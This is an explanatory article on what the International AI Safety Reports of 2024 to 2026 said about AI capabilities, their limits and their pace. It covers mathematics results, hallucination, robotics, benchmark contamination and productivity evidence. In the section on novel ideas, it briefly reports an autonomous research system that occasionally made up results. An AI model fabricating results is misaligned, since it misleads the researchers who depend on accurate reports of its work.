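# What the International AI Safety Reports said about AI capabilities and their pace, 2024 to 2026

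## What the reports are and the terms they use

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings, and how people might manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series, and about thirty governments nominate experts to advise him. Between May 2024 and February 2026, his team published an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates. In four of these five publications, Bengio and a changing group of experts assessed what AI could do and how fast it was improving.

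### Origin and authorship

The series began at Bletchley Park in England, where governments held the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of 2 November, the countries present, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (one of the main prizes in computing), and promised to provide a secretariat. The report was to summarise the best existing research, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations.

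In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) then set out detailed rules. The chair picks the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and makes the final decisions on content, including wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, though a member who still objects can ask for the objection to be noted. The UK government said good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, had inspired the rules.

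Governments choose the panel but do not write the text. The second full report had a writing team of over 30 people (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers decided which comments to adopt. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which build many of the models the report assesses.

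The panel's July 2025 membership list, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, includes professors, civil servants, Canada's chief science adviser and a Sony executive. It also includes a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 report does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the series has a long-term international home.

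Bengio (2024) explained that the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, makes no recommendations because policymakers must choose how to balance opportunities against risks, and how much caution to show where a risk remains ambiguous. Bengio (2025) aimed to make the first full report, *International AI Safety Report*, relevant to policy but "not in any way prescriptive". Avoiding recommendations presumably also makes it easier for nominees of rival governments to work on one document. Both editions leave out how regulation might speed up or slow down AI, so their estimates of future progress rest mainly on technical factors.

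### The editions

| Edition | Published | Experts | Capability findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Chapter 2 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | Chapter 1 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 18 writers and 23 senior advisers, besides the chair and panel | "Capabilities" section |
| 2026 report | February 2026 | Over 100 | Chapter 1 |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that one publication a year could not keep pace with the field. The Second Key Update (Bengio, 2025), published in November 2025, covers safeguards and risk management. Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel that released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but that report is not part of the series.

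The evidence in these reports ends before their publication dates. The first full report covers research published before 5 December 2024, eight weeks before the report appeared, and the 2026 report covers research from before December 2025. A fair check of the reports has to start from these cutoff dates.

Some of the evidence has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves faster than journals. The first full report puts an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company, and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. Many references in the capability chapter have one.

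All the editions cover general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. The tasks may all be in one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies. General-purpose AI is a much less demanding term than artificial general intelligence, which typically means a possible future AI that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

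### How developers train and run a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and the largest models have trillions of weights. The network gives random output at first, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the output improves.

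Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computation. In Bengio's example from the interim report, the model receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. When the prediction is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. After billions or trillions of examples, the model has learned a broad range of facts and patterns. Pre-training PaLM, an early large language model, took 50 days on 6,144 chips. The 2026 report describes pre-training on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

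This stage produces a "base model", which holds a good deal of knowledge but is not yet good at following instructions or doing a particular job. Post-training, which the first two editions mostly call "fine-tuning", refines it. Developers may train the model further on a chosen collection of examples, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer or, in a version suited to mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

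Developers build products, called systems, by combining one or more models with other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. Running a finished model to get an answer is called inference, and each run uses computation. Developers keep changing their systems after release, often by further fine-tuning, so a product's abilities can be rather different from one month to the next even if its name stays the same.

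An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, lets the agent use tools, keep notes and carry out a plan. For example, Manus, one of the agents mentioned in the 2026 report, can search the web for a product and buy it, while a plain chatbot can only recommend one.

"Compute", short for computational resources, can mean the chips and data centres themselves or the amount of calculation they perform. For training, researchers measure that amount in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. In the interim report, Bengio describes a ten-billion-fold increase, from about 10¹⁵ FLOP for the average notable model of 2010 to 10²⁵ for Inflection-2, a 2023 model. This compares an average with the largest publicly reported figure. According to the same chapter,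 average training compute doubled about every six months, which over thirteen years gives a roughly 67-million-fold increase. These figures are estimates. The researchers who made them expect to be within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models such as GPT-4, whose developers did not disclose the figure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly.

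### Behaviour and capability

A score of that kind records how a system behaved, and researchers infer a capability from it. Bengio noted in the interim report that the field has no widely accepted definition of "capability" and that nobody can observe one directly. Researchers observe what a system does with particular prompts and tools in many contexts, then summarise the results to form an impression of what it can do.

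That impression can understate what a model can do. Users and researchers have often found ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by telling it to think step by step. In the first full report, Bengio cites a review of 16 techniques that developers can apply after pre-training. These generally used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, yet improved results about as much as five times more pre-training compute would have. Giving a model tools, such as a web browser, also lets it do things it otherwise could not.

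Researchers can also overestimate a model's abilities, for example by testing its counting and arithmetic only with numbers that are common in its training data. Two studies cited in the first full report found that language models fail at these tasks more often when the numbers are rare in that data.

These errors make claims that AI cannot yet do something less reliable than claims that it can, even before any new model comes out. A few clear successes show that a system can do something at least some of the time. To show that it cannot, a researcher would in principle have to try every prompt, tool and setting, and Bengio calls it particularly challenging to make sure that a capability is absent.

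### Four kinds of statement and four verdicts

The judgments in the series also differ in what would prove them wrong. Some describe AI at the time, while others extrapolate a past trend, state that something is possible, or describe how much experts disagree.

| Kind of statement | Example | Where it appears | Verdicts it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | AI-generated videos generally last less than a minute | Interim report | Held, overtaken |
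| Extrapolated trend | If trends continue, some models will use roughly 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026 than the largest of 2023 | First full report | Not yet due, then held or overtaken |
| Feasibility | Rapid scaling "may remain physically feasible for at least several years" | First full report | Not yet due, held, overtaken |
| Range of opinion | Progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | First full report | Usually too wide to test |

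A judgment has *held* if it still agreed with the facts in December 2026. It is *overtaken* if AI has since done what the writers said it could not do, or if events have gone beyond the figures they gave. An overtaken judgment need not have been wrong when written, since a limit can be real in January 2025 and gone a year later, and the writers usually added "currently" or "yet". A judgment is *not yet due* if the date it names is still in the future, and *too wide to test* if almost no outcome could have counted against it.

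Statements of present fact are the simplest to check, since they name no future date and later systems either show the same limit or do not. Trends need more care because they are stated with an "if". A statement about what steady growth would lead to could still be right even if growth slowed. But a minister reading it in 2025 would have taken it as a guide to what was coming, so the useful check is whether the trend continued.

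A judgment that rapid scaling is feasible is easier to confirm than to refute. It will be confirmed if companies keep scaling up rapidly for several years, but it won't be refuted just because they stop, since they may have run out of money or interest. Only a physical obstacle, such as too little electricity or too few chips, would refute it.

A range of expert opinion is the hardest kind of statement to prove wrong. Readers can check whether experts disagreed that widely at the time, but the answer tells them little about AI. The ranges have not narrowed over time. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every outcome except AI getting worse.

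## The lists of what AI can and cannot do

Three editions list tasks that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can perform, and separately list tasks that it cannot. Bengio and his writers drafted the first two lists for the interim report in May 2024, then revised both for the January 2025 and February 2026 editions. The lists come with no poll or count of experts, so "most experts agree" presumably reflects the writers' own reading of the field. Most entries are plain statements about what AI could or could not do at the time.

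### How the lists changed

The list of things AI could do grew from three entries to six, then shrank to five.

| Subject | Interim report (May 2024) | First full report (January 2025) | 2026 report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Helping programmers and writing short programs | Helping programmers and doing small to medium-sized software tasks | Writing and debugging code for narrow, well-defined tasks |
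| Conversation | Fluent over several turns | Fluent in many languages | Fluent in many languages |
| Mathematics and science | Textbook problems | Textbook problems up to graduate level | Well-posed, exam-style problems at graduate level |
| Images and video | No entry | Images hard to tell from photographs | Highly realistic images and short video clips |
| Research | No entry | Finding and summarising information from many sources | Helping with research, for example by reviewing literature and analysing data |
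| Mixed media | No entry | Working with text, video and speech together | No entry |

Between the first two editions, the programming entry went from short programs to small and medium-sized tasks. The 2026 edition described these tasks by how clearly they were specified instead of by their size. The mathematics entry changed in the same way, from "textbook" to "well-posed, exam-style" problems. This suggests that by 2026 the reports treated vagueness as a bigger obstacle than difficulty, with AI able to solve quite hard problems if they were stated exactly.

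The list of things AI could not do had three entries in each of the first two editions and five in the latest.

| Subject | Interim report (May 2024) | First full report (January 2025) | 2026 report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Developing entirely novel complex ideas | No entry | Solving maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning |
| False statements | Reliably avoiding them | Consistently avoiding them | Avoiding them with very high reliability |
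| Robotics | Useful tasks such as housework | Useful tasks such as housework | Useful tasks such as housework |
| Long projects | No entry | Independent multi-day programming or research | Independent multi-day projects |
| Languages | No entry | No entry | Performing as well in languages with much less digital presence than English |

The housework item stayed on the list almost word for word. The item on false statements also stayed but became stricter, so a system that met the 2024 standard for accuracy might not meet the 2026 one. The item on multi-day projects depends on how long AI agents can keep working without going wrong. The item on novelty disappeared in 2025 and came back in 2026 in a narrower form.

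The First Key Update of October 2025 has no such lists. Its nearest equivalents are single sentences, such as Bengio's remark that AI systems had become useful research assistants "but not yet autonomous scientists".

### Novel ideas in mathematics and science

In the interim report, Bengio paired each skill that AI had with a related limitation. For example, a language model that could look up information had matched the combined performance of expert forecasters at estimating the probability of future events, which showed that models could bring existing information together and reason about it. However, their ability to form entirely new concepts appeared "to be limited", and Bengio cited one study for this.

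The January 2025 list has no such item, but the omission does not seem to reflect a change of mind. In the same edition, Bengio reported that some scientists still thought AI lacked humans' deep conceptual understanding and abstract reasoning.

Six months later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They solved five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. This was a large advance on the textbook problems of the earlier lists, but it is weak evidence about novelty. Olympiad setters already know a solution to each problem and choose problems that a gifted teenager can solve in a few hours. Bengio wrote in the First Key Update that tests of mathematics favour problems with clear answers and established methods, whereas working mathematicians often have incomplete information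 and several possible approaches.

He also reported weak results from AI's attempts at original research. One autonomous research system had produced papers with shallow literature reviews, a high rate of failed experiments and, occasionally, made-up results. AI-generated research ideas scored lower on quality than human ideas that were later published, though this is a demanding comparison because most human ideas are never published.

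In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues therefore put "novel insight" back on the list of things AI could not do, together with "heavy compositional reasoning". Compositional reasoning means building a solution out of many smaller steps, so one mistake can make the whole solution wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 50-step solution correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Two studies cited in the first full report found that models' error rates rose faster with the number of steps than this kind of calculation predicts.

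The 2026 edition also contains evidence against its own entry on novel insight. In the same section, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, and that researchers had used AI, with high-level human guidance, to design new proteins that worked in the laboratory. They noted that such results often depended less on the model's raw power than on how people had built it into a larger system. Even so, it is hard to see how a system could beat a long-standing algorithm without something that counts as novel insight.

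The expert views they cited on future progress were also fairly cautious. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that by 2027 AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. They disagreed on whether the new reasoning skills would carry over to fields other than mathematics and programming.

Within three months, AI had begun to solve well-known open problems. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI announced in May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium problems,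 and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Williams counts 706 significant results. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, a very high success rate for research. The single prompts left little room for a human to supply the ideas.

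OpenAI followed this on 24 November by solving what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). The first result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

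The best-known result came four days before these. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers *s* is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians can extend to almost all other values of *s*. The hypothesis is that, apart from a known and uninteresting family, every value of *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes up to *x* stays very close to a smooth estimate, with an error of at most about √*x* times the logarithm of *x*.

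Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages. No human referee could read that in a reasonable time, so the case for the proof rests on software. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the first checks, found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

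A day after the release, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis is the right one, which experts in number theory had already examined.
- Alpöge's code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
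- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the library's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs by different developers.

The last two checks matter most for a proof of this length. A program might contain a valid proof of something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis, or pass only because of a bug in one checker. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument if ordinary set theory is sound.

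*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how much of the thinking came from Claude. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem, set in function fields. In outline, Stepanov constructed a function that vanishes *m* times at each of the *N* points he wanted to count. A function of degree *D* can vanish at most *D* times, so *N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and a large *m* forces *N* to be small. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times at one point, and Alpöge compares looking for one to trying to differentiate whole numbers.

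Alpöge had two ideas from a toy version of the problem, one of which was already new, and he chose the setting for combining them. This led to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating one extra vanishing. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one line that would astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

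The objection that a human expert steered the work has some force for the Riemann proof but much less for the October manuscripts. The objection that an argument descended from Stepanov's is not entirely novel would also rule out most human mathematics, which builds on earlier arguments too. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, offers a better standard. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Williams, he said that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge's account describes something very like such a connection. Williams adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will help elsewhere, but an idea can be novel even if it has no other use.

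There is less evidence from natural science. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right and exposed errors in several of the human solutions. The problems were well-defined and the model did not have to come up with them, so the test measures long chains of reasoning more than original ideas.

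The item on novelty is *overtaken* in both its 2024 and 2026 wordings. Others had also expected slower progress. According to Williams, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz notes that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement.

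### False statements

A language model learns to produce likely text, which can be false. Researchers call it a "hallucination" when a model makes something up, such as a citation, a biography or a fact. In the interim report, Bengio linked this fault to creativity, since a model that can generate new examples can also fabricate them. He described invented citations and facts as common, and the first full report repeats this almost word for word.

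By January 2025 the best systems scored above 92% on average in undergraduate-level tests of subjects such as chemistry and law, so they held a great deal of knowledge, but they could not always retrieve it. Bengio gives the example of a model whose training data included the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". When a user asks who the ninth chancellor was, the model sometimes fails to name him, though a person who had learned that sentence would find the question trivial. Models also missed subtle factual distinctions and contradicted themselves.

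Irrelevant material could also make models less accurate. When researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school word problems, the accuracy of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model fell by 17.5%. Bengio and colleagues restated this finding in general terms in 2026. They warned that users may trust wrong answers because the models sound fluent and confident, and concluded that people still had to check AI output in fields such as medicine and finance.

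The clearest error counts from 2026 come from technical work, where someone can establish the right answer. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts (0.4%) the day after posting them, because of a sign error. The share of faulty papers could be higher, since some mistakes take longer than a day to find. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra gave one wrong final answer out of 50 (2%).

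Both figures show that leading models still made confident mistakes in late 2026, even in their strongest subjects. They don't measure how often chatbots invent citations in everyday use, which was the main problem raised in the reports. Technical tests use well-defined problems, and a model may do much better on these than on a question about an obscure person.

Mowshowitz gives a different kind of example, in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude's certainty had no good basis, and a reader without expert knowledge would have had trouble noticing. However, a low probability is not strictly a false statement, and human forecasters were also far too pessimistic.

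This item has *held*, most clearly in its 2026 wording. Whether AI now meets the looser 2024 standard depends on what "reliably" means, since a 2% error rate might be fine for a student's homework but unacceptable for a prescription. In mathematics, people have got around the problem by using independent programs to check the work. Such programs checked Claude's 17 million lines, and because they reject each faulty step, errors don't pile up unnoticed in a long proof. No comparable checker exists for most statements about history, law or a patient's symptoms.

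### Household robots

By 2024, a general-purpose model could turn an instruction into a plan for a robot. Given the instruction to tidy a table, for instance, it could work out that the robot should find the cup, pick it up and take it to the sink. Producing the movements was harder, and the interim report called models' ability to generate robotic actions "relatively rudimentary".

The first was scarce data. Language models learn from the vast amount of text already on the internet, but no similar store of robot movements exists. To collect one, researchers generally have to run physical robots, which is slow and difficult to do on a large scale. The second was motor control, which turns a robot's decisions into the right force at each joint. Researchers had yet to combine it well with general-purpose models. The same edition describes 25 virtual characters, run by ChatGPT, that lived together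 in a simulated town and matched some aspects of human behaviour, though unlike robots they did not have to handle physical objects.

In January 2025, Bengio described three new ways to get around the shortage of data:

- Developers could train a system on many videos with text descriptions, then on a much smaller set of videos with actual robot commands.
- They could use an existing AI model to translate videos of humans into action plans for robots, and train a robot on those plans.
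- They could train on video alone and let the model work out the actions for itself, so that it could adapt quickly to a new robot even if it had only watched people.

He wrote that these studies suggested the new methods would "soon open up the data bottleneck", a rather hopeful prediction by the standards of the series.

A year later, it had partly come true. Bengio and colleagues described a new class of "vision-language-action" models, which take in instructions and camera images and output motor commands. Two of them, π₀.₅ and Google's Gemini Robotics, could carry out a series of physical steps in an unfamiliar room when given a command such as "clean the kitchen". However, the room was a controlled environment, and the models still did badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events, both of which are common in ordinary homes. Bengio and colleagues also raised safety concerns,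 since a robot's mistake can injure someone or break something.

The entry therefore *held* when the 2026 edition repeated it in February 2026. A robot that cleans a test kitchen has done some housework, but "useful" implies that it saves the owner more trouble than it causes, and the evidence did not show that. The verdict for December 2026 is provisional because the 2026 edition includes no research from December 2025 or later, and AI's record in mathematics shows how much can change in a year.

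Robots may improve more slowly than AI systems that do mathematics. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times and use a program to reward the correct answers. A robot learning to load a dishwasher has to make each attempt in real time, and it may break dishes. Simulation and video can reduce the need for physical attempts, but robots' difficulty with unexpected events suggests that they had not eliminated it by early 2026.

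### Uneven ability

Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that they vary widely from task to task in ways people would not expect. A person who can solve olympiad problems can also count the chairs in a photograph, but an AI system that solves them may miscount the chairs. The 2026 edition reports that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space, and recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. In one study, a pop-up advertisement on a website derailed an AI agent's entire task.

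The First Key Update cites a study in which leading models did much worse than humans at another spatial task, recognising different views of the same object. These failures make it risky to judge AI by analogy with people. An employer can assume a good deal about what else a job applicant with a mathematics degree can do, but a gold-medal score at the olympiad supports no similar assumption about a model.

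Performance also varies with language and culture, which is why the 2026 list has an entry on languages other than English. In an evaluation covering 83 languages, models performed substantially worse in those that use non-Latin scripts or have little material online. In another study, models answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States correctly, but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. These gaps arise because most training data is in English and comes from Western sources. Many benchmarks are in English too, so developers are less likely to notice the problem. This entry held in February 2026, and the 67-percentage-point gap in the study of everyday culture would be hard to close.

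Scarce data may also explain part of models' trouble with physical space, since people seldom write down what an object looks like from behind. Training methods probably widen the differences. Developers can automatically reward a correct proof or a working program, so models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming. Good judgment about which of two half-finished plans to drop is much harder to reward.

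The general judgment that AI's abilities are uneven still holds, and the contrast grew sharper during 2026. In mathematics, AI moved from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, while the best robots described in the 2026 edition had coped with kitchens only under controlled conditions. Williams raises the possibility that this unevenness will last, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". He also presents the view that the proof is a sign of approaching superintelligence.

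The specific examples are more likely to become outdated than the general judgment. The studies of counting and spatial reasoning tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers can often fix a specific weakness once researchers publicise it. A model released in late 2026 may well count chairs correctly but fail at something nobody has thought to test.

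## Test scores and practical use

Most of the evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, and every edition warned that a high score may be a poor guide to performance outside the test. In the interim report, Bengio distinguishes two kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks internal validity if it poorly measures performance even on the test itself, for example because it has too few questions or some of its official answers are wrong. It lacks external validity if the score does not carry over to real tasks.

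### The MATH benchmark

MATH, a set of word problems released in 2021, went from very hard for AI systems to nearly solved in three years. Its problems range from primary-school level to ones that challenge winners of international competitions. AI systems scored around 5% when it came out. Two years later GPT-4 seemed to reach 42.5%, and researchers then raised this to 84.3% by finding better ways to use the model. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%.

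In the first full report, Bengio wrote that o1 had matched "expert human testers", but the only tester was a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other human baselines rest on just as few people. The human performance figure for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, comes from a single graduate student. The people who write a benchmark's official answers also disagree, partly because their cultures and expertise differ. Scores also do not measure some kinds of human competence, such as coping well with unusual cases.

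A benchmark also becomes less informative as the best systems approach full marks. In 2020, models did much worse than the average human test subject on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. In January 2025, Bengio reported an average above 92% on undergraduate-level tests of this kind, and a year later the 2026 edition gave "over 90%" for MMLU. Models had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in the meantime, but MMLU scores had almost no room left to rise.

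### Why a score can be too high

Companies train models on text from the internet, which contains many benchmarks and their answers. A model's training data may therefore include the exact questions it is tested on, a problem known as data contamination. Bengio wrote in May 2024 that developers had "accidentally" trained some models on benchmark solutions, and he repeated the claim without "accidentally" in January 2025. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues warned that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

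The First Key Update reports that models' output overlapped word for word with the problems in SWE-bench Verified by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. It also reports that the best reasoning model, without outside tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on LiveCodeBench Pro, which was designed to limit contamination. Test-makers can also limit contamination by keeping their questions secret, as the makers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath do.

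A model that has never seen a question may still have seen many like it and be repeating a memorised pattern. Bengio was fairly confident about this in the interim report, where he wrote that models' odd weaknesses indicated that they relied partly or fully on memorised patterns. In January 2025 he sensibly revised this, presenting it as a hypothesis of some researchers and adding that some models had done well on mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data. In 2026 AI disproved the idea that models only memorise by solving important open problems in mathematics, which had no known solutions to memorise.

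Researchers can test for memorised patterns by changing a problem's wording but not its mathematics. Someone who understands the method should do equally well on both versions, so a lower score suggests that the model relied on familiar wording. For example, o1-preview's score fell by 17.5% when researchers added irrelevant sentences to school problems. In the First Key Update, Bengio cites a larger effect: reasoning models' performance fell by 65% in the worst case when researchers rephrased benchmark questions. Other studies found models reaching correct answers through faulty logic, which a test that marks only the final answer would count as success.

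Bengio also noted in January 2025 that findings about what a model can do often disappear when researchers rerun the experiment or try different data. He recommended large, varied sets of questions that grow over time. The problem affects his own reports too, since many of their statements about specific abilities rest on one or two studies.

### Harder exams and more realistic work

As models approached full marks on older tests, researchers wrote harder ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam. Models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% of its questions correctly, and by August 2025 the best models had reached about 26%. However, the First Key Update cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. If so, someone who answered all of those questions correctly would be given a score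 of only about 70% on them.

Harder questions do not make a test more like a job. The First Key Update therefore also reports on simulated work, where the best AI agents of the time did rather badly:

- They completed fewer than 40% of tasks in customer-service simulations, which experts had judged realistic in 90% of cases.
- In a simulated small software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails.
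- They succeeded only 12% of the time on open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip or buying something.

Bengio partly blames agents' inability to learn on the job. Unlike a new employee, who picks up how an office works and who knows what, these agents could not adapt through working relationships. The figures come from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

The 2026 edition calls the difference between test results and real-world performance an "evaluation gap". Bengio and colleagues attribute it to tests that are out of date, contaminated or too narrow. In one study they cite, an agent wrote working code that would have passed an automatic test, but people still had to do a lot of work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In medicine, AI systems diagnosed some simulated patients more accurately than doctors did,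 but were not reliable or consistent enough for clinics.

One study cited in the 2026 edition also found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model would perform together. This matters because most people who use AI at work use it as an assistant.

### What programmers produce with AI

Some of the most direct evidence on this point comes from programming, because researchers can compare what people produce with and without AI. In January 2025 Bengio cited studies of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, that found productivity gains ranging from 8–22% in one study to 56% in another. An asterisk marks the 56% study as company-linked research, but the 8–22% study has no such mark.

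The First Key Update reports two newer results that seem to conflict. In large experiments at several companies, developers with AI code-completion tools finished 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained most. But in a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. If the company developers worked the same hours as before, finishing 26% more tasks means they spent about 21% less time on each, which is similar in size to the slowdown in METR's trial.

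Both results could be right. METR's developers worked on large, complex programs they already knew well, and Bengio suggests they may have been able to make a change faster than they could coordinate with an assistant. A newcomer to the same program would have more to gain. Sixteen people is also a small sample, and the AI tools of late 2026 are much better than those in the trial.

METR's most lasting finding may be that developers thought AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down. This weakens the evidence from surveys, in which developers generally report that AI helps them. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. That doesn't show that the tools made them more productive, since people can adopt a tool because it makes work feel easier.

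Productivity depends on the quality of code as well as the speed of writing it, because poor code creates more work later. One study cited in the First Key Update found that AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human solutions and used far more memory. Others found that AI tools encouraged shortcuts that saved time at first but made programs more expensive to maintain, especially when nobody reviewed the code properly.

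### Forecasting future events

Bengio and his writers did not always follow their own advice about test results. In the interim report, they wrote that language-model systems that look up information can "match the aggregate performance of expert forecasters". *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, but it did not quite match the human forecasters.

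The system has a language model break a question into smaller ones and write search queries for news articles. Another model discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. Language models then reason about the summaries and each give a probability, and the system combines these into one forecast. Halawi and colleagues tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system could search only for articles from before the date of each simulated forecast, which largely removes the risk of leaked answers.

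They marked the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a forecast *f* (between 0 and 1) and an outcome *o* (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) is

(*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The system's average score was 0.179 and the human crowd's was 0.149 (lower scores are better). The system's forecasts favored the correct outcome 71.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the crowd's. The best model without news articles, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, so the full system closed about half the gap between that model and the crowd.

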